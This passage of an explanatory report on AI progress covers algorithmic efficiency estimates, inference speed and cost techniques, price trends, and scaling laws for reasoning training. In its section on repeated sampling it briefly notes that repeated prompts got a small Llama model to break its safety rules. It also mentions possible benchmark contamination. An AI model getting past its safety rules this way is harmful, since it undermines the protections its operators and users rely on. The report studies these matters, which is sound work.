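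They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017. At the loss of 5.3, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Published estimates put further gains at a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these four gains come to about 76. The estimate by Ho's team for 2012 to 2023 implies a total gain of 22,000, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

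### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach's team suspected that the missing factor came from model size. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, then fitted a power law to the reducible loss of each architecture. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the transformer with the four older components and 0.067 for the LSTM. The newer components barely changed the slope, while the switch from LSTMs to transformers made it much steeper.

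If the slopes differ, the gain depends on the amount of compute. If a developer gives a transformer ten times the compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times its previous compute to match the improvement, so the transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a 77-fold advantage.

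The switch from Kaplan's rule for dividing a compute budget to Chinchilla's also matters more at larger scales. Kaplan's rule adds training text too slowly as the budget grows, so the imbalance between model size and text gets worse. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla's rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.8 at 10²¹ FLOP and 7 at 10²³. The formula uses the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. It also assumes that developers switched from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, but for many models, outsiders don't know which rule the developers used.

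At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the team took as typical of notable models in 2023, the gains add up as follows:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the newer components | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The first two rows give the paper's main figure, that two changes account for 88% of the progress. This figure covers only the 3,360-fold gain the team could reconstruct. A factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 remains unexplained, and the total leaves out better data and everything that happens after pretraining.

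The reconstruction depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTMs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the team extended the curve to budgets some 100,000 times larger. With the curve held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485 if the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller and 35,860 if it were 25% larger. The slopes also depend on tuning, which Lourie and colleagues found demanding for small models. Researchers have spent years learning to tune transformers and have published little on how LSTMs scale, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two changes still accounted for most of the total in every variation Gundlach's team tried.

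### Measured against what?

If efficiency gains grow with compute, the yearly rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, inventing nothing new but increasing compute 4.1-fold each time, roughly the historical rate for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. But their efficiency stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

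The rate also depends on the size of the compute budget. With a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. Developers with the largest budgets improved their efficiency by a factor of thousands. The 2024 estimate of an 8-month halving time combines these cases, and part of the progress it measures over time may come from growing budgets.

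### How much of it is data

In these calculations, a better method often includes better training text, which Gundlach's team did not test. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested it in 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the text varied, they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss.

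At the largest budget, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying these gives 44, but the combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. As in the experiments with components, multiplying separate gains overstates the total.

Patel and Han warn that careful text selection may help small models more than large ones, which have capacity for lower-quality text. Many inventions of the period, such as methods for keeping training stable, also made very large training runs possible without reducing the compute needed for small ones. An experiment of this size does not measure that benefit.

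### Catching up with an earlier model

A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. Aaron Scher, who wrote the paper, combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of 13 score levels, he picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line to those models. In the median result, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most put the factor at 57.

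| Estimate | What counts as the same result | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on fixed text collections | 2.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability on the common benchmark scale | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, compared with an LSTM at growing budgets | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 if the difference in slopes changes by 25% |
| Patel and Han | Average of ten benchmarks at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
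| Scher | Index score that an earlier model had reached | 16 or 57 | 2 to 200, around an overall judgement of 20 |

Scher's rate is higher partly because developers catching up to the frontier can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the count includes only the small model's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Scher includes such models because developers who are catching up do have this advantage. Ho's team excluded known cases in 2025 because they wanted to measure what a developer gets from the compute of a single training run. A laboratory at the frontier can't expect the same saving because it has no stronger model to learn from.

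Unlike the 2024 study, Scher's figures include improvements from post-training and from longer reasoning before an answer, but they leave out the compute used for both. Developers may also have trained newer models for the kinds of task in the index, which would exaggerate the gain.

Individual models can also distort the rates. At a score of 45, the fitted line implies that compute needs fell 30,000-fold a year. The first model to reach that score was xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody invented a tenfold improvement in that week. Ho's team tried nearly the same method in an appendix and considered it unreliable. Their median result was 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 400. Scher replies that the team's preferred method depends on just three families of models.

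His comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba is easier to interpret. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. This is evidence that the training compute needed to match an older model falls quickly, though the newer model also wrote far more tokens per answer. Anson Ho guesses that software progress as a whole, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

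### Forecasting across a change of method

A scaling law fitted to LSTMs in 2016 might have predicted the loss of larger LSTMs very well, but it could not have predicted that a different architecture would appear the next year, or that the new architecture's loss would fall faster as models grew. A law fitted to today's models likewise applies only until developers change the architecture or training method.

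Small experiments don't reliably show which inventions will matter in large models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in the smallest models that Gundlach's team trained, so a lab that tested only models of that size could have underrated the transformer. Labs can also overrate an invention. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

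Even so, the combined gains from these inventions have looked fairly regular from year to year. Gundlach's results may explain why, since one old invention can produce steady yearly gains when compute budgets grow steadily. In that case, the trend would slow if compute stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as only weak evidence against extrapolating from past progress. Anson Ho adds that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

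Progress can also stay regular through a change of method that nobody forecast. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend in benchmark capability forward from September 2024, just before developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. Their projection was only slightly too low for the following year, although the earlier scores gave no indication that reasoning models would come next.

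## Why models answer faster and more cheaply

Developers pay once to train a model, then pay again each time someone uses it. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations to produce a token, and a current AI chip can do that arithmetic in tens of microseconds. Users wait longer than that, mainly because the chip must first fetch the parameters from memory.

### The memory limit

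A chip keeps a model's parameters in its main memory and can hold only a small part of them next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. It therefore has to read all of them again for each new token. *EfficientRollout* (2026) approximates the time per step as the longer of two times:

time ≈ max(bytes to read / memory bandwidth, operations / arithmetic speed)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read per second. Suppose each of the 70 billion parameters takes up one byte. Suppose also that the chip reads 8 trillion bytes and performs 4,000 trillion operations per second, which are round figures for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Then

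reading: 70 billion / 8 trillion = 0.00875 seconds

arithmetic: 140 billion / 4,000 trillion = 0.000035 seconds

Reading the parameters takes 250 times as long as the arithmetic, so a single user can get at most 1 / 0.00875, or about 114, tokens per second. A chip with faster arithmetic and the same bandwidth would not raise this limit. Doubling the bandwidth would double it. Splitting the parameters between two chips that read at the same time would also double it, if not for the time the chips need to exchange results.

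Actual systems are slower than this because they don't always read at full speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measures the shortfall by dividing the ideal time per token by the median of 30 timed steps. New chips have not removed the bottleneck. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when Nvidia replaced its A100 chip with the H100, arithmetic speed grew more than bandwidth, so memory became the limit in more situations.

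Unlike the tokens of an answer, the tokens of a prompt are all known in advance, so the model can process them together and use each parameter the chip fetches for every token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes 0.035 seconds, four times as long as reading the parameters. The time needed to process a long prompt therefore depends mostly on arithmetic speed, while the time needed to generate a long answer depends mostly on memory speed.

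### Reading fewer bytes

The simplest way to raise the limit is to store each parameter in fewer bits, which is called quantization. At 16 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 billion bytes and the limit is 57 tokens per second. The limit rises to 114 at 8 bits and 229 at 4 bits. The drawback is that the parameters must be rounded. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so if those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.137 becomes 0.1. Practical schemes choose the steps separately for small groups of parameters to keep the errors small, but the rounded model still differs slightly from the original and may be less accurate.

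The layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts. A small network called a router picks a few of them for each token, so the chip has fewer parameters to read. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. At one byte per parameter, the limit for one user is about 2,670 tokens per second, compared with 267 if the model used them all. The chip still needs enough memory for all 30 billion. When it serves many users at once, their tokens go to different experts, so it has to read most of the parameters, though it still does less arithmetic.

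Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared the cost of running models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science. Among models with publicly downloadable parameters, mixture-of-experts models mostly gave the best value at moderate and high budgets, while ordinary models were cheaper at the lowest accuracy levels. The team suspects that experts stop being useful below a certain model size. It also warns that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had other advantages.

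Distillation cuts the number of parameters. If a 7-billion-parameter model can replace the 70-billion-parameter one, the limit rises tenfold, to about 1,140 tokens per second. The smaller model usually lacks some of the larger one's abilities, and the gap may be greater on tasks that were rare in its training. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* attributes part of the recent fall in prices to quantization and distillation.

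### Keeping earlier work

When a model produces a token, attention uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These don't change as the text grows, because the mask stops later tokens from affecting earlier positions. Systems therefore store them in a cache. Without it, the model would process the whole text again for each new token. For a text of 10,000 tokens, each new token would then require 1.4 million billion operations, which would take 0.35 seconds, so the user would get about 3 tokens per second.

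The cache takes up memory, and the chip has to read it for every token along with the parameters. Its size is

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value sets per layer × numbers per key × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values and 128 numbers per key. At two bytes per number, the cache grows by 327,680 bytes per token. After 10,000 tokens it holds 3.3 billion bytes, which lowers the limit only from 114 to 109 tokens per second. After 100,000 tokens it holds 33 billion and the limit falls to 78.

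Another technique speeds up attention, mainly in training and in reading long prompts. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, a straightforward program fills a table of 10,000 by 10,000 scores, writes it to main memory and reads it back, many times in every layer. FlashAttention, the best-known alternative, works through the table in blocks small enough to fit in the memory next to the arithmetic circuits. It keeps running totals for the softmax, so it gets the same result without storing the full table.

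### Serving many users at once

A chip generating text for one user has a lot of unused arithmetic capacity, so it can serve other users at the same time with the same parameters, which is called batching. Suppose 100 users each have a text of 1,000 tokens. To generate one token for each user, the chip reads the parameters once and all 100 caches, a total of about 103 billion bytes, in 0.0128 seconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.0035 seconds, so reading memory still limits the speed. Each user gets 78 tokens per second instead of 114, but the chip produces 7,800 tokens per second in total, 68 times as many. If the chip costs the same per hour, each token costs about one sixty-eighth as much.

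Batching has diminishing returns because users share the parameters but each has a separate cache. For the models and chips that *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) analyses, reading the caches takes so long that memory remains the bottleneck at every batch size, unless the texts are shorter than about 200 tokens. Larger batches also slow down each answer, though they make tokens cheaper.

### Speculative decoding

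Speculative decoding uses the spare arithmetic to speed up a single answer. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe how a small draft model can work ahead of the large target model:

1. The draft model writes the next k tokens one at a time, which is quick because it has few parameters.
2. The target model processes all k tokens in one pass, as it would a prompt. This gives its own probabilities for each of the k positions and for the one after them, while the chip reads the large model's parameters only once.
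3. The program checks the drafted tokens in order. If the target model gives a token probability p and the draft model gave it q, the program accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least as large as q.
4. At the first rejection, the program discards the remaining drafted tokens. It draws a replacement from the tokens to which the target model gave more probability than the draft model did, in proportion to the difference. If it accepts all k tokens, it adds one more from the target model.

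The acceptance rule ensures that the text follows the target model's probabilities exactly. Suppose the only possible tokens are A and B. The target model gives A 60% and B 40%, while the draft model gives A 80% and B 20%. The draft model proposes A 80% of the time, and the program accepts it with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%, so A appears 60% of the time. The program rejects A in another 20% of cases and always replaces it with B. The draft model proposes B in the remaining 20%, and the program always accepts it, so B appears 40% of the time in total, matching the target model. If the system always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random, the program accepts a drafted token only if it matches the target model's choice.

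Each pass of the large model yields between 1 and k + 1 tokens. If the program accepts each drafted token with the same probability a, independently of the others, the expected number is

1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

For a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096, or about 3.4 tokens per pass. The speed-up is smaller because drafting takes time too. If the draft model needs a fraction c of the large model's time per token, *Sequoia* (2024) gives the speed-up as the expected number of tokens divided by kc + 1. With c = 0.05, that is 3.36 / 1.2, or 2.8.

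An acceptance rate of 0.8 is near the top of what researchers have measured. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports rates of 0.53 to 0.82 in the original tests. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter draft model with a 7-billion-parameter target and found an average rate of 0.54, with the highest rate in chat and the lowest in mathematics. With k = 4, that average gives about 2.1 tokens per pass. If the draft model takes a seventh of the target's time, the speed-up is only 1.3 times. Developers can raise the acceptance rate by training the draft model to match the target, which matters more here than how well the draft model writes by itself.

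A busy server also has less spare computing capacity for checking guesses. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models this trade-off and estimates that speculative decoding raises output by 66% for Llama 3 70B and doubles it for Llama 3 405B, at an acceptance rate of 0.8 and a fixed cost per token.

Caching, batching, FlashAttention and speculative decoding leave a model's probabilities the same, apart from tiny rounding differences that can arise when they change the order in which the chip adds numbers. These differences may occasionally lead to a different token, but they don't make the model less accurate on average. Quantization and distillation change the probabilities, so developers have to test how much these methods reduce accuracy. Mixture of experts is a model design that developers usually choose before training.

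### What happened to prices

Providers usually charge per million tokens, and researchers disagree widely about how fast the price of a given level of ability has fallen. In 2025, Epoch AI took well-known models' scores on six benchmarks and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that matched each score. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it answered 33% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 answered 53% correctly and cost $0.12. Epoch AI fitted a trend line and estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year. For other scores and benchmarks, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

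The price per token is a misleading guide to the cost of a task when models use different numbers of tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, Epoch AI reports, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. The price per token must therefore have nearly tripled, even though solving the problems became cheaper.

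Gundlach and colleagues multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that gave the best value, and about half as fast across all models. Epoch AI had found higher rates, and the team attributes the difference to the extra tokens that reasoning models generate, the later period studied and the much larger number of models per benchmark.

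Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of better methods from the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition. They used the price trend for models whose parameters are public, because any company can run such a model and its provider therefore can't charge much more than the cost of running it. After they divided out the falling price of hardware, a gain of about 3-fold a year remained. They attributed this to better algorithms, a broad category that includes training data, distillation and mixture of experts.

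*The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, updated Epoch AI's work on prices in September 2026, this time counting tokens as well. It estimates that the price of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Emberson and Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. OpenAI's o3 answered 81% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall.

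The cost of a new level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. On average it drops 66% per quarter at that point and 32% per quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. One possible explanation, which the report doesn't test, is that a developer without rivals can briefly charge a high price. If so, some of the fall comes from shrinking profit rather than greater efficiency.

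The lowest estimate comes from Zhu (2026). *The Price of Intelligence* measures the change in price per token across the whole market, not just for the cheapest models, by modelling 18 months of list prices as a function of each model's capability and the month. At constant capability, prices fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly, and all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, and Zhu found no decline in the first seven months of 2026.

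| Estimate | What the price buys | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A token from the cheapest model with a given score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given score on a benchmark, among the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | A given score on a benchmark, by the cheapest route | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
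| Zhu | A token at constant capability, across all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Zhu's focus on the whole market explains only part of the difference between his results and those of Epoch AI's first study. When he tracked only the cheapest model above a capability threshold, the price per token still fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the threshold. His study also starts in 2025, after many of the declines in Epoch AI's first study. In addition, the price per token doesn't reflect savings from shorter answers.

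Zhu could not determine whether the price of a completed task had fallen, and he withdrew an earlier version's result on this question. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to assume that it also held for earlier months. His data include just 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's lowest costs, so they can't be used to check the 13-fold rate. The two studies that did count tokens found rates of 5- to 13-fold, which agree fairly closely. These rates are the better guide for customers willing to switch whenever a cheaper model appears, but few customers do this, so most will have saved less.

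All of these estimates rely on benchmarks, and developers may train their models for the tests. Zhu found that six of the nine benchmarks he could check worked differently for newer models, as one would expect if test questions had leaked into training data. Excluding those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under one method it reduced the estimated yearly price decline from 53% to 30%. The cost of useful work may therefore have fallen more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

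### What the savings pay for

Lower prices let users apply more computation to each problem. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and a program can check the answers automatically, then ten independent attempts will include at least one success 89% of the time. After a tenfold fall in price, those ten attempts cost what one used to. The gain is usually smaller because real attempts are not fully independent, and a model that lacks a necessary idea may fail every time. Users can also spend the savings on longer reasoning within a single attempt.

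Techniques that speed up answers also help developers during training. *EfficientRollout* found that writing out the model's attempts took nearly 70% of the total time in reinforcement learning, on average, so doing this faster lets a developer train on more attempts in the same time.

The most capable models have become more expensive to run, even as matching the performance of older models has become cheap. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that the cost per task is rising because models now complete longer tasks. On tasks of a length that frontier models complete half the time, the models cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share has not risen.

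Higher spending accounts for a large part of some measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant. Spending mattered much less on mathematics and software engineering. Anyone forecasting a test score therefore has to assume how much developers will spend on each answer.

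## Reasoning training and longer thinking at answer time

Developers can improve a model's answers without making the model larger. They can let it write out its reasoning, let it attempt a problem several times, or train it on problems whose answers a program can check. Some of these gains follow curves separate from the pretraining loss curve.

### Writing out the steps

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) credits the technique to Wei and colleagues, who obtained such steps through prompting in 2022. Suppose a model is asked the price of 12 pens when a pack of 3 costs €2 and the shop takes 10% off. To answer at once, it has to predict "7.20" directly from the question. If it reasons first, it can write that 12 pens make 4 packs, that 4 packs cost €8, and that 90% of €8 is €7.20. Each of these steps is much easier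 to predict than the answer alone, and attention lets the model use the results it has already written.

The steps also add computation. In a model with 70 billion parameters, 1,000 tokens of reasoning add about 140 trillion operations before the answer begins. But a mistake in an early step can spoil everything after it, unless the model later writes a correction.

### Training on answers that a program can check

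Prompting brings out only the reasoning that a model already tends to write. Reinforcement learning can make useful reasoning more frequent. A common version works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, say 16. Because it draws tokens at random, the attempts differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the submitted code on a set of tests. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
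3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those of attempts with a negative advantage less probable.
5. The updated model goes on to new problems.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Good training problems are therefore ones the model solves some of the time.

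This training doesn't require anyone to write example solutions, and the program doesn't evaluate the reasoning. But the method needs tasks with checkable answers, so its main uses have been in mathematics and programming.

Reasoning training can produce large gains. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 48,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 programming problems. The model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step for 200 steps, or about 1.6 million attempts in total. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 14.3% to 46.2%.

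### Many attempts at one problem

A user can also have the model attempt the same problem again and again. Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 5%, its pass@10 is 40% (1 − 0.95^10), its pass@50 is 92% and its pass@100 is 99.4%.

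A high pass@k helps a user only if the user can identify the correct attempt. For computer programs, running tests is often enough. Without a check, the user might take the most frequent answer, but that will usually be wrong if the correct answer appears only 5% of the time.

On a single problem, then, the probability of failure shrinks exponentially: each additional attempt multiplies it by the same factor, 0.95 in the example. Averages over a whole test behave differently. For several models and tests, researchers had found that

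−ln(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are fitted constants. Once the model solves most of the problems, the left side is close to the share still unsolved, so that share falls as a power law, which is much slower than an exponential. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out to explain the discrepancy. They looked at 128 mathematics problems one by one and confirmed that failure on each did fall exponentially. The power law came from averaging over problems of very different difficulty.

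Suppose, for example, that the success probabilities of the problems in a test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), which is 1 in 10 after 9 attempts and 1 in 100 after 99. A problem with a success probability of one half would have a failure rate of 1 in 512 after 9 attempts and practically zero after 99. By then, more than 99% of the remaining failures come from the hardest 5% of the problems. The failure rate on each of those still falls exponentially with more attempts, but so slowly that the average does not fall exponentially.

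Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b only if the number of problems with a success probability near p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is close to zero. If success probabilities are spread evenly, b is 1. A smaller b means more very hard problems and slower progress. With b = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts. If a test has no tail of very hard problems, the failure rate falls faster than any power law. They found one case of this in tests of how often repeated prompts could get a small Llama model to break its safety rules. Every prompt in the set worked within the permitted number of attempts.

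This explanation also gives forecasters a better method, which is to estimate the distribution of success probabilities and calculate pass@k from it instead of extending a line through the averages. On artificial data with a known exponent, this made the relative error about ten times smaller. But after 100 attempts, a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 looks the same as an impossible one, so forecasters have to assume a shape for the low-probability end of the distribution, which matters most.

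### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

Unlike repeated sampling, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and developers have quickly increased the compute they use for it. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model. That was 3.75% of the compute used for its pretraining. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on its predecessor, o1.

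These figures come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who wanted to know whether such training can be forecast the way pretraining can. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. It trained on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, from which the team held back 1,000. Every 100 training steps the model attempted each of the 1,000 problems 16 times, and the team recorded the share of correct attempts. They fitted this pass rate with the formula

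R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1.7, the value in the team's largest run, the model has made 76% of the gain at twice C_mid, 91% at four times and 98% at ten times. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

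The team compared many training recipes in short runs, combined the best choices into one recipe, and removed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of those runs closely matched the rest. For the largest test, they fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 100,000, which is about 52 days on the 80 GPUs they used for a run. They also trained a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, fitting a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolating to 45,000. The measured pass rates stayed close to both forecasts.

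The forecast depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law of the kind used for pretraining, fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the long run, predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning every problem solved. The S-shaped curve predicted 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. When the team left out the first 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve's stayed the same. Three repeated runs of the recipe at a smaller scale gave ceilings within a range of ±0.015, so the S-shaped curve's forecast was about as accurate as chance variation between runs allows.

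The ceiling differed between training recipes. Computing the last layer at higher numerical precision raised one recipe's fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer reasoning and giving it more problems per training step each slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate. A developer who compared recipes using only a little compute would have made the wrong choice in both cases.

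This is good evidence that a stable run can be extrapolated to two or three times its compute, but much weaker evidence for longer extrapolations. Making the run stable also took work. The team's initial recipe broke down at about 3,500 GPU-hours, which a smooth curve fitted to the earlier points would not have predicted. By then, more than a tenth of the attempts had grown so long that they were cut off before reaching an answer.

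### Why early points say little about the ceiling

Two imaginary training runs both start with a pass rate of 20% and have B = 1. One has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 80% and reaches its midpoint at 20,000.

| GPU-hours | Run with a 50% ceiling | Run with an 80% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21.4% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 | 22.7% | 22.9% |
| 2,000 | 25.0% | 25.5% |
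| 4,000 | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| 10,000 | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| 100,000 | 47.3% | 70.0% |

The runs differ by half a percentage point at 2,000 GPU-hours and by 23 points at 100,000. With 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, chance alone can shift each measurement by about 0.3 points, so the forecaster could hardly tell the runs apart at 2,000 GPU-hours.

The formula shows why. As long as C is much smaller than C_mid, it is nearly the same as

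R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C / C_mid)^B

Early in the curve, the effects of a higher ceiling and a later midpoint cancel out. With B = 1, for example, doubling both A − R₀ and C_mid leaves the early curve unchanged. The two effects can be separated only once the curve starts to flatten, and by then a large part of the gain has already happened.

### Extrapolating to other kinds of task

Khatri and colleagues measured progress on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether forecasts also work for established benchmarks, including some in fields that the model had not trained on. They fitted scores from the first 200 training steps, continued to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute, and compared the results with two extrapolations. One was the S-shaped law. The other was a log-linear law, in which every doubling of compute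 adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R₀ + B_lin × ln(C / C_ref)

B_lin is the slope, and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. Because this law has no ceiling, it must fail eventually, but over a limited range it looks almost the same as the S-shaped one.

The log-linear and S-shaped laws fitted the first 200 steps about equally well, so the team could not tell from the quality of the fits which law would better predict later scores. For the model trained on mathematics and programming, the log-linear law predicted a gain of about 6.6 points on AIME 2024 for each doubling of compute. The S-shaped law predicted a ceiling of 46.6%, and the model had already reached 46.2%. Its later scores flattened on AIME, another mathematics test and a planning test, so the S-shaped law was more accurate. The log-linear law predicted better for a model trained on mathematics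 alone.

Extrapolations to about twice the compute were reliable in mathematics and for the average of the five benchmarks, but less reliable in programming and planning, where scores fluctuated more during training. The fitted ceilings were especially sensitive to how compute was measured. On a programming benchmark, the same run and scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading such values as real limits.

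### Does the training create abilities or bring them out?

If a model fails a problem before reinforcement learning and solves it afterward, it may have learned something new, or it may just be more likely to produce a solution it could already produce. Pachocki's view that pretraining supplies latent capabilities and later training elicits them would suggest the second explanation.

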